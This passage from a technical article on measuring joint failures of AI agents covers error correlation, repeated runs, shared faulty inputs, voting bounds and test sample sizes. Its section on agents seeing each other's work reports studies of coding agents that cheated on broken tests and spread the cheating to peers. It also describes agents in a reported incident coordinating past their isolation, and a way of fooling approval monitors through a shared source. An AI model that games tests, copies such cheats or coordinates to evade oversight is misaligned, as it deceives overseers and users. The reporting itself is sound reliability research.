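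*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that removing suspected leaks from a set of real forecasting questions barely changed the correlation between three models' errors. The average correlation was 0.771 on all 568 questions and 0.781 on the 414 that remained. These figures are correlations between error sizes, so they are not comparable to φ. The check also works only for leaks that researchers can detect, and Kuai and colleagues note that existing methods have trouble with paraphrased questions. Writing new questions after the models' training has ended avoids the problem.

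### Benchmarks with too few errors left

A benchmark that models have almost mastered gives little information about how they fail. If two models each get 98% of 800 questions right, each makes 16 errors. φ is then 0.36 if they fail together on six questions and 0.43 if they fail together on seven. At 80% accuracy, one more joint failure would change φ by less than 0.01.

Tieman and Markou found this shortage on GSM8K. To study how often a whole panel gave the same wrong answer, they needed each panel to have at least 30 questions that every member had missed at least once in five attempts. Only 1,414 of the 501,942 panels qualified, so they left GSM8K out of that analysis. On the 90 questions they used from AIME, a mathematics competition, 16,813 panels qualified. The researchers say that benchmarks that models have mastered pull their measured associations toward zero. The partial correlation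 was −0.03 on GSM8K and −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam, although the two tests differ in much more than difficulty.

Harder questions produce more errors to count, but they may be less like the agents' actual work. Two models that miss the same graduate physics problems may fail on different insurance claims. An operator could check this by grading both models' answers on a few hundred real claims and seeing whether the φ from the physics problems predicts the models' joint failures better than their error rates do.

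## Errors that come from shared inputs and from other agents

Most of the correlations so far come from models that each answered a question on their own. An agent's run, by contrast, can take dozens of steps, and a second run of the same task can end differently. Several agents may also read the same document, call the same tool or see one another's messages. All of this can change how often they fail together.

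An agent can also fail in more than one way. When refunding a customer, it might refund the wrong amount, refund the right amount twice, or issue the correct refund but report that it checked a receipt it never opened. Two agents could have a high error correlation φ for one of these failures and a φ near zero for another.

Some runs fail before the agent has made a genuine attempt at the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) therefore separates these runs from those in which the agent tried and scored badly. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of failed runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a call and crashed the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written. Two agents that use the same provider could crash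 on the same tasks in this way, and a table of right and wrong answers would show only that both failed.

### Item, model and run

When an agent fails a task, the task may be hard, the model may be weak, or the run may have gone badly by chance. The title of *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, names these three possibilities. Repeated runs help to separate them. Here are invented failure rates for two models that each attempt four tasks many times:

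| Task | Model 1 fails | Model 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% of runs | 0% of runs |
| B | 100% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 0% |
| D | 50% | 50% |

Half of all runs fail, so the error indicator has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It splits into four parts:

- **Item:** the tasks' average failure rates are 0%, 100%, 50% and 50%. Their variance is 0.125, or 50% of the total.
- **Model:** the models' average failure rates are 62.5% and 37.5%. Their variance is 0.016, or 6%.
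- **Run:** if a model fails a task with probability d, its runs on that task have variance d(1 − d). The average is 0.0625, or 25%.
- **Item and model together:** the remaining 0.047, or 19%, comes mostly from task C, which only Model 1 finds hard.

The split matters for choosing a backup. After Model 1 fails, a second run of Model 1 also fails 90% of the time, while a run of Model 2 fails 50% of the time. The φ is 0.73 between two runs of Model 1 and 0.33 between a run of Model 1 and a run of Model 2. A second run of the same model helps only when the first run failed by chance. A different model also helps with tasks like C, but neither helps with task B.

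If each model attempts each task only once, nobody can tell task C from task D, because a failure by Model 1 alone looks the same on both. With only a few runs, chance also makes the measured failure rates differ more than the true rates do, and the calculation has to correct for this.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that task difficulty changes every model's score but not the ranking, as long as all models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Leaderboards therefore don't need to correct for difficulty, but it often accounts for the largest share of joint failures.

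#### How much a repeat adds

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars and databases. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. The overall failure rate was 76%. Lee's counts imply that a retry succeeds after about 10% of failures, compared with 24% if the runs were independent.

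The intraclass correlation is the share of variance in an agent's results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. For pass-or-fail results, it roughly equals the φ between two runs of one agent. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found values of at least 0.71 in four collections of coding-agent runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found values from 0.30 to 0.77 for different models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants.

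The formula for the effective number of votes also applies to repeated runs of the same task. With an intraclass correlation of 0.71, ten runs of one task give as much information about an agent's overall failure rate as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.71), or about 1.4, runs on separate tasks. Running 100 tasks ten times each therefore produces 1,000 results but only about as much information as one run each of 135 separate tasks.

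Repeated runs need the same care when comparing two agents. If one agent fails 4 of its 10 runs on a task and another, working separately, fails 5 of 10, the estimated chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The 100 possible pairs of runs all come from one task, so they are not 100 independent observations. Wang and colleagues recommend treating each task as a cluster when calculating uncertainty, which means resampling whole tasks with all their runs.

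The steps within a run are not independent either, so a run of twenty steps does not amount to twenty separate tests. For each task, Lee identified the tools that most successful runs used. After a call to a tool outside that set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

#### Software repair

Tests of software repair provide some of the best data for comparing agents, because many agents have attempted the same bugs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) collected 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Almost every agent attempted every bug, so researchers can calculate φ for any pair of agents and the all-wrong rate β for any panel. But with only about one run per agent and bug, they can't distinguish bugs an agent always fails from bugs it happened to fail that time.

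*Continue or Restart?* compared two agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, by running Qwen3.5 in each on the same 7,102 tasks. An agent framework is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. SWE-agent solved 47.3% and OpenHands 33.2%, but the solve rates for individual tasks had a rank correlation of 0.67, so tasks that were hard in one framework tended to be hard in the other. That correlation compares success rates over repeated attempts, so it is not a φ and doesn't directly give how often two single runs both fail.

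### Giving agents the same faulty input

Difficult tasks make agents fail together even when everything they read is correct. A wrong document or instruction that they all read can also make them fail together. The beta-factor model uses past events to estimate the proportion of failures with a common cause, but an experimenter studying agents can introduce the cause and observe its effect.

Comparing agents that receive a faulty input with agents that receive a clean one isn't enough. The fault makes each agent fail more often, and that alone raises the joint-failure rate. If it doubles the failure rates of two independent agents, they fail together four times as often. A better design has two faulty conditions:

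1. Prepare several corrupted versions of each input.
2. In the shared condition, pick one version at random and give it to every agent.
3. In the independent condition, pick a version at random for each agent separately.
4. Compare how often the agents fail together.

An agent's expected failure rate is the same whether agents share one version of an input or draw versions independently, because each agent is equally likely to receive any version in both conditions. Suppose an invoice has two corrupted versions, and any agent fails on version A with probability 90% and on version B with probability 10%. Each agent then fails half the time in both conditions. Two agents that receive the same version both fail (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41% of the time, while two agents with independent draws both fail 0.5² = 25% of the time.

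The same arithmetic applies to hard and easy items. The difference between the conditions in how often both agents fail is the covariance of their failure rates across versions. If every agent failed 50% of the time on each version, both agents would fail together 25% of the time in either condition. Finding no difference therefore doesn't establish that a shared fault is harmless, because the versions may have been about equally damaging.

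#### The repair study

Zinner (2026) used this design with eight routes in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, a working paper from Future Shock. A route is one model served by one provider, so the eight routes are not necessarily eight unrelated models. The analysis covered 1,677 synthetic items involving arithmetic, constraints, information extraction and tool calls. To pass, a response had to flag the corruption, identify what was wrong and supply the exact repair in a required form.

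| | Independent corruption | Shared corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| At least four of eight routes fail | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| All eight routes fail | 4.59% | 6.98% |

The average rose by 0.68 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −0.12 to 1.45, which includes zero. The number of items that all eight routes failed to repair rose by about half, from 77 to 117, an increase of 2.39 percentage points (interval 0.95 to 3.82). Someone who monitored only the average would hardly have noticed a difference.

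Even with independent corruption, the routes failed together more often than chance would predict. Eight independent routes with an average failure rate of 59.23% would all fail on at most 1.5% of items. These routes all failed on 4.59%, and differences in item difficulty probably explain part of the gap.

Zinner's main analysis divided the variance across items in the share of failing routes by the variance expected if the routes were independent. When the routes have equal failure rates, this ratio equals the panel's size divided by its effective number of votes. The ratio was 1.129 times as high with shared corruption (interval 1.060 to 1.203), so sharing the corruption reduced the panel's effective number of votes by about 11%.

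The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the result. The analysis weighted every item equally, although the plan was to weight every task type equally. Zinner also omitted a check that should have come before data collection, and the study fails it in retrospect. The figures in the table come from additional analyses whose intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured, because a route could give the right final answer without producing the exact repair. For wrong final answers, the ratio between conditions was 1.061, with an interval of 0.992 to 1.135, which includes 1 (no difference). The evidence that shared corruption concentrates failures is therefore weaker for final answers, which most users would care about, than for exact repairs.

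#### Conflicting instructions

Zinner's earlier study, which also estimated how much joint failure remains after adjusting for difficulty, included several tests with faulty inputs. In one, a severe conflict between instructions raised joint failure 4.3-fold (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Zinner designed this as a stress test and does not claim that such conflicts are common in use. The test also did not keep the average damage equal, so some of the increase may come from each model failing more often.

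A separate experiment did keep the damage equal and used faults the models could recover from. A panel of nine older endpoints showed one modest increase in joint failure from shared wrong evidence, but Zinner considers the data too limited to confirm it. In a newer panel of six endpoints and 100 items, the intervals were consistent with no change. Tests with shared faulty instructions were also inconclusive. Together with the repair study, these results suggest that the effect of a shared fault depends heavily on the fault, and that a single multiplier for "shared input" would be misleading.

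### When reviewers share their evidence

Many companies require several approvals before an agent can delete data or change a security setting. The paper by He and Yu that introduced the two reviewers with a common database proposes counting how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough reviewers to get an action approved. Suppose five reviewers vote and three approvals authorize an action. If three of them rely on the same outdated monitoring feed, one fault can be enough. Adding two more reviewers with their own feeds doesn't help if three approvals still suffice.

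He and Yu simulated three reviewers, any two of whom could approve an unsafe action:

| Reviewers | Unsafe approvals after one evidence fault |
|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% |

These figures follow largely from the assumptions. The simulation gave each reviewer that received the faulty evidence a preset chance of being misled, and it contained no language models. If that chance is 90% and the reviewers err independently, at least two of three will approve 97% of the time. "Different models" was only a label, so the table can't show that choosing different models is useless, since a real model might notice a contradiction that another overlooks.

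In the simulation, reviewers with separate evidence disagreed 91% of the time when a fault reached only one of them, compared with 26% when they shared the evidence. This disagreement would alert an operator to the fault even if the vote went wrong.

He and Yu also prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but reported no results on them. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database that is still in use. One source wrongly shows no activity, while two others correctly show active users. Giving three models the same wrong source, and then giving each a different source, would directly test the simulation's main claim.

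The evidence from real models is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite Luca Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, in which every reliable way of fooling a group of payment monitors worked through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. But Zinner had predicted that changing the agents' sources would reduce their dependence more than changing a model endpoint, and in two tests changing the endpoint reduced it more. Separate sources help most when a source is wrong, but a different model may help more when the sources are sound and the model misreads them.

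### Faults in tools and messages

Shared tools can fail too, and agents notice some failures much more often than others. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted one fault into the tools of an agent working on a multi-step task, such as booking travel or managing files. Six models attempted 24 tasks. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. Even that figure may overstate how often agents noticed the fault, because they reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had inserted none. Telling agents to check every result made no measurable difference.

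A tool that returns wrong values is therefore likely to be more dangerous to a panel than one that stops working. But Kraishan tested one agent at a time, so the detection rates don't show how often several agents miss the same wrong value.

Random variation between runs also makes the damage from a fault hard to measure. Two runs of the same model without an inserted fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the four types of fault, only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement with a fault-free run, to 39.9%. An experimenter who assumed that fault-free runs always agree would have blamed the faults for ordinary variation.

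Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, removed, delayed or altered messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, with three models and three ways of organizing the agents. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the receiving agent could still read what remained.

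How the agents were organized mattered much more than which model they used. Under message faults, a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, a sequential one 3.3%, and a hierarchical one 3.2%. The flat arrangement's advantage came mostly when faults hit the last handoff, where agents pass evidence to the agent that checks or decides, because that agent could often get the evidence by another route.

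The same data indicate how often models fail together. When a run failed, switching to another model under the same fault rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of cases, so the replacement also failed in at least 95.5% of them. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. Models can fail together in this way without sharing a weakness, because no model can use evidence it never receives. A benchmark that gives every model complete information would not reveal this kind of joint failure.

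Agents also fail to use information they already have. When Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model made these judgments, and the researchers have not yet checked them against human judgments. Still, if this pattern is common, a second agent that reads the neglected evidence may help more than one that reads only the first agent's conclusion.

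### When agents see each other's work

Agents can also fail together because one follows another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

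In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may have made every agent more likely to cheat, which would widen that gap. Another experiment avoids this difficulty by changing the number of accepted cheats in the record. Increasing it from zero to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

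Showing one agent's work to another can by itself strongly correlate their cheating, as the GPT-4.1 figures illustrate. Suppose agent 1 cheats on 9% of problems, and the system accepts its work and shows it to agent 2. Agent 2 then cheats 86% of the time after seeing a cheat and 9% of the time otherwise. Both cheat on 7.7% of problems, and φ is about 0.60. If the agents worked separately and cheated independently at 9% each, both would cheat on 0.8% of problems and φ would be zero.

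Rejecting a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A visible cheat gives other agents a working method even when it is labeled as not allowed. Catching an error in a panel may therefore not be enough if other agents can still read it.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, no agent cheated. The effect differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

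Messages can also reduce shared errors. In one experiment, a single cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Testing agents separately can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often they fail together.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found a much smaller effect. The experiment gave coding tasks that could not be completed honestly to 420 teams of three agents. The cheating rate was 62.9% when a scripted teammate said nothing, 66.2% when it said that it had cheated, and 55.7% when it said that it had reported the problem.

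The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Ozer and colleagues gave each agent a different task, so agents had no code to copy from a teammate's message. Their agents also cheated often without encouragement, and some models nearly always or never cheated, which left little room for their rates to change. Vaid's experiments combined a working example with a sign of approval, which probably has a stronger effect than a remark in a chat. Both studies used tasks with a broken test, so neither measures how often ordinary mistakes spread between agents.

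The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can influence one another even when their designers didn't intend it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could exchange messages through shared infrastructure. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, which gave them the same reason to look for a way around the rules. They then began to direct one another. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Testing agents individually would therefore be a poor way to predict how many would join such an attack.

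### Testing agents together

When two agents work separately, φ includes the effects of tasks that are hard for both and of any faulty inputs in the test. It does not include the effect of messages between the agents, which can be measured only by running them together.

One way is to run the same two agents on the same tasks in many separate sessions and compare different pairings of their runs. Suppose each agent fails 20% of the time in every condition:

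| How the two runs are paired | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Expected from the failure rates alone | 4% |
| Same task, different sessions | 8% |
| Same task, same session, messages off | 10% |
| Same task, same session, messages on | 13% |

Tasks that are hard for both agents add 4 percentage points. Conditions that the agents share within a session, such as a temporary tool fault, add another 2. Messages between the agents add 3. Measuring the agents while they work separately would give the φ in the second row, 0.25, while the agents in use have a φ of about 0.56.

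Real failure rates would probably change when the agents can communicate, as they did in Vaid's experiments, so the experimenter should report each agent's rate along with the joint failures. The comparison also can't identify a fault present in every session. A document that is always wrong looks like a hard task, and the experimenter would have to replace the document to find the fault.

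## How many tests a claim about joint failure needs

Suppose a company wants to promise that its two agents will both miss the fault in fewer than 1 in 10,000 documents. It tests them on documents drawn at random from its real work and finds no joint failures. How many documents must it have tested to justify the promise?

If the true joint-failure rate is r, the chance of a clean result on n documents is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a rate of 1 in 10,000 should produce a clean result at most 5% of the time, so

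n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

A common shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the rate to be ruled out. If joint failures do occur, the company needs a longer test:

| Rate to rule out | Tasks needed with no joint failures | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

These numbers are for a one-sided limit, since the promise concerns only how high the rate could be.

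Good agents can still fail such a test. If their true joint failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the promised limit, they have a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 documents without a joint failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends setting limits on both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one before calculating the number of tests.

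A small test can easily miss rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test with 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass without a single failure 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would pass 77% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes them. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, however, 299 prompts are enough to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

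### Why measuring φ is not a shortcut

Testing two agents separately is not enough to calculate their joint-failure rate, because that rate also depends on the correlation between their errors. Two independent agents with 1% error rates would fail together on 1 in 10,000 tasks. With an error correlation φ of 0.1, the rate would be 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099, or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times as high. At the same φ, each agent's error rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to bring the joint-failure rate back to 1 in 10,000.

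The company could measure φ by counting joint failures, but these agents would produce only about 11 in a test of 10,000 tasks. The 95% interval for the joint-failure rate would run from 0.05% to 0.20%, which would put φ between about 0.05 and 0.19.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument about aircraft software. Regulators may require a failure probability of no more than one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for one failure.

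Voting among several programs doesn't remove the need for extensive testing. If three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million executions, independence implies that a majority fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the probability anywhere between zero and about 1%. To narrow that range, engineers must measure how often pairs of programs fail together. But whenever two of the three programs fail together, the system fails, so in a very reliable system these joint failures are at least as rare as the system failures the engineers set out to rule out.

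A long test without joint failures can also be misleading. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would show no joint failures about 92% of the time. Engineers who took such a test as evidence that the programs fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

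Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a test without failures justifies. If a system has run for some time without failing, and you know nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will run for that long again without failing. Likewise, if the two agents have processed 30,000 documents without a joint failure, they have an even chance of getting through the next 30,000 without one, and only a 9% chance of getting through the next 300,000. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar systems, can justify more confidence, but that record is usually short. If eight earlier systems built in the same way all met their targets, similar reasoning gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting its target.

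Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They deny ever setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though people often cite their work for one. They add that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, so the doubt is now about whether the test judges answers correctly.

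This applies strongly to language-model agents, which can process 30,000 documents quickly. If the answer key wrongly marks both agents as failing on 1 document in 10,000, the test will show about three false joint failures. If the key misses half of the real joint failures, finding none supports an upper limit of only 1 in 5,000 on the joint failure rate.

### A vote among three models

Tunctürk and colleagues estimated reliability from much less evidence. Their agent reads images of web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and returns the codes for a substance's official hazard statements. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the listed codes. They tested three vision-capable models individually and compared them with a majority vote, which kept each code that at least two models reported.

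Nine substances, ten runs each and three models made 270 runs, of which three ended in server errors. The last column assumes that 80% of the substances in actual use have more than one hazard statement:

| | Failed runs, one statement | Failed runs, several statements | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
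| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the models | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The ranges show how much the estimates change with the statistical assumptions made before seeing the data, and do not include sampling error. The vote did better than the two weaker models but did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini. The calculation counts the vote as failed whenever two models fail, so the two weaker models can outvote the best one.

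When the researchers varied the beta factor (the share of failures with a common cause) from 0 to 1, the upper end of the calculated range rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The effect was small because they defined the factor as a share of the best model's failures, and that model, GPT-5-mini, hardly ever failed. Their calculation leaves out any cause that affects only the two weaker models. If Qwen had also failed on all seven runs where Gemini failed, the vote would have failed on about 10% of the runs with several statements, compared with about 4% if the models failed independently.

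They also allowed the voting program itself to fail. If it fails with probability v, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

Adding models cannot bring this below v. With v at 5%, the vote's range rises to 8.3–10.8%, which is no clear improvement even on Gemini. The vote's one observed failure also came from the way it combined answers. A Gemini call had failed, so the other two models had to agree on every code, and one had left a code out.

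#### Why 267 runs are not 267 tests

Qwen's 30 failures came from just three substances. It failed all ten runs on each of them and passed every run on the other four, so the last nine runs on each substance only repeated the first result. If we treat the 70 runs as independent, the 95% interval for its failure rate is 31% to 55%. The interval widens to 10% to 82% if we count each substance once, as three failures in seven.

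The difference matters even more for a model with no failures. Seventy independent successes would show that GPT-5-mini's failure rate on substances with several statements is below 4.2%, but seven show only that it is below 35%. When Tunctürk and colleagues repeated their analysis by substance, the range was 0.4% to 33.5% for the best model and 4.8% to 40.7% for the calculated vote, so the data are not enough to tell which is better.

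The experiment provides almost no evidence about error correlation either. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although we would expect about three such runs if their failures were independent. But all of Gemini's failures came from one substance. A substance picked at random has a 4 in 7 chance of not being one of the three on which Qwen failed, so the lack of overlap is unsurprising. The researchers also chose the nine substances by hand, and a random sample from actual use could give different failure rates.

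AI companies also report counts that mix tasks and attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result based on repeated attempts at one task and an Anthropic result that counts tasks with 30 attempts each. Neither count can be used as the number of independent tests in the formula at the start of this section. A reported failure rate of 0% is even less informative if the company doesn't say how many tests it ran.

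### Checking a claimed tolerance of 0.99

Some reliability claims rest on an assumed correlation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting a task into small steps and having several models vote on each one. The goal is to meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. The paper states that 11 agents with 5% error rates can tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99.

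That would be surprising, because agents with a correlation of 0.99 are nearly copies of one another, and 11 copies of an agent that fails 5% of the time will be outvoted by their own errors about 5% of the time. An unusual definition could explain the claim, but the paper defines ρ as the Pearson correlation between two agents' error indicators, which is the same as φ. It then gives this bound:

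P(vote fails) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(vote fails if agents are independent) + ρp

Here p is one agent's error rate. The reasoning behind the bound is that on a share ρ of tasks, all the agents succeed or fail together, and on the rest they fail independently. For 11 agents with p = 5%, it gives:

| Correlation ρ | Bound on the vote's failure rate | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00058% | 5.8 |
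| 0.08 | 0.40% | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.50% | 5,000 |
| 0.99 | 4.95% | 49,500 |

Even independent agents miss the target of 3.4. The figure of 0.99 comes from an algebra mistake. Setting the bound equal to a target T and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (T − P_ind) / (p − P_ind)

where P_ind is the failure rate of a vote among independent agents. The printed formula has p − T on top, which gives 1 − ρ instead. With 13 agents, P_ind is about 1 per million, and the correct formula gives a tolerable correlation of about 0.00005.

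Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. At that correlation, their bound allows about 4,000 failures per million, more than a thousand times the target of 3.4 per million. But they report reaching the target in three business applications. In their appendix, they derive these defect rates from the formula for independent agents rather than by counting observed failures. Showing such a low rate by testing would take about 880,000 steps without a failure.

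The actual system could do better than the bound if its agents give different wrong answers. It could also do worse, because the bound holds only for the kind of dependence it assumes. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, consider agents that all have the same chance of failing on a given task, with that chance varying from task to task. With a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.1, the failure rate of a very large panel's vote could be anywhere from zero to about 2.3%.

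A panel of 11 agents can also exceed the bound. Suppose each agent fails 60% of the time on the hardest 1.5% of tasks and 4.1% of the time on the rest, and that agents fail independently of each other on any given task. Each agent's error rate is then about 5% and the correlation between agents' errors is about 0.1, but the majority fails on about 1.1% of tasks, more than twice the bound. A claim about how often a majority vote fails therefore needs a direct count of the vote's failures.

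### Matching the test to the work

These calculations all assume that the test tasks resemble the system's actual work. Engineers describe that work with an operational profile, which gives the kinds of tasks a system receives and how often each occurs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this profile to weight test results, because the same model can be reliable for one group of users but not another.

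Here is an invented example for two agents that review contracts:

| Kind of contract | Share of actual work | Both agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 0.1% |
| Unusual | 15% | 1% |
| Very long | 5% | 6% |

The joint-failure rate in use is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.53%. A test with equal numbers of each kind, scored without weights, would give 2.4%. The company should average the joint-failure rates with these weights and then calculate φ from the weighted totals. Averaging the φ values of the three kinds would leave out the correlation that arises because both agents fail more often on long contracts.

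The profile is uncertain too. If very long contracts could be anywhere from 3% to 10% of the work, with the share of routine contracts changing to compensate, the joint-failure rate ranges from 0.41% to 0.83%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 0.53%, and a better log of incoming contracts would narrow it. In the hazard study, the range for the vote was 2.6 percentage points wide, and grew to 3.8 when the share of single-statement substances was allowed to vary from 5% to 35%. Most of the width still came from uncertainty about the models.

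Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that a model starts each task afresh. They warn that their method does not suit agents whose memory or tools carry effects from one task to the next. For such agents, a whole session may have to count as one test.

### Sampling hard tasks on purpose

If most joint failures come from a few recognizable kinds of task, a team can test those tasks more heavily, then weight the results by how often the tasks normally occur. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* with arithmetic word problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. They counted a failure when the majority of several answers from one model was wrong.

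The failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The method starts with random versions of a problem, notes which values appear in the failures, and samples those values more often in the next round. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs to get an equally precise estimate. On another problem, the method saved no runs with the same model.

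For one model and problem, the saving grew from about 4-fold with four answers per vote to 16-fold with sixteen. Voting removes random errors, so the failures that remain are mostly on inputs that the model consistently gets wrong. Joint failures between different models may also be concentrated on particular inputs, which would make the method well suited to them, but the study did not test this. It also used small models and problems that a program could vary and grade.

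Sampling hard tasks more heavily can still leave the overall joint failure rate uncertain. Suppose 1% of a company's documents are poor scans, and two agents fail together on 10% of these and on 0.01% of the other documents. A random sample of 2,000 documents would contain only about two joint failures. A sample of 1,000 poor scans and 1,000 other documents would contain about 100, enough to estimate quite precisely that poor scans add 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. But the other 1,000 documents would probably show no joint failures, which would establish only that their rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The overall rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.4%.

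The danger is greater when the team is wrong about which tasks are hard. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates become very unstable when the sampling method rarely selects some of the cases that cause real failures. A team should therefore always draw part of its sample at random from the whole workload. It should also decide whether to estimate a failure rate or find faults quickly, which *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) treats as separate goals. Collecting the worst cases helps developers fix an agent, but those cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate unless their selection probabilities are known.

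### A protocol for a team

A team that wants to make a claim about joint failure could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, including the model versions, instructions and tools, what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable rate and the confidence level. For a backup, count the tasks on which both agents fail. For a vote, count wrong final answers.
2. Estimate the operational profile from a log of recent tasks. Divide the tasks into kinds that someone can recognize before knowing the answer. The number of hazard statements would not work for this, because it is part of the answer. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest a substitute such as the size of the molecule.
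3. Grade a few hundred tasks as a pilot to see roughly how often each agent fails and on what. Use the results to plan the number of tests. If the team can't afford that many, it should weaken the claim now.
4. Draw new tasks at random within each kind, and record every task's chance of selection. Spend the budget on different tasks before repeating any.
5. Run the agents together, as they will run in use, with the same shared sources, messages and rules for handling a failed call. Count a crash as a failure if it would leave the user without a result.
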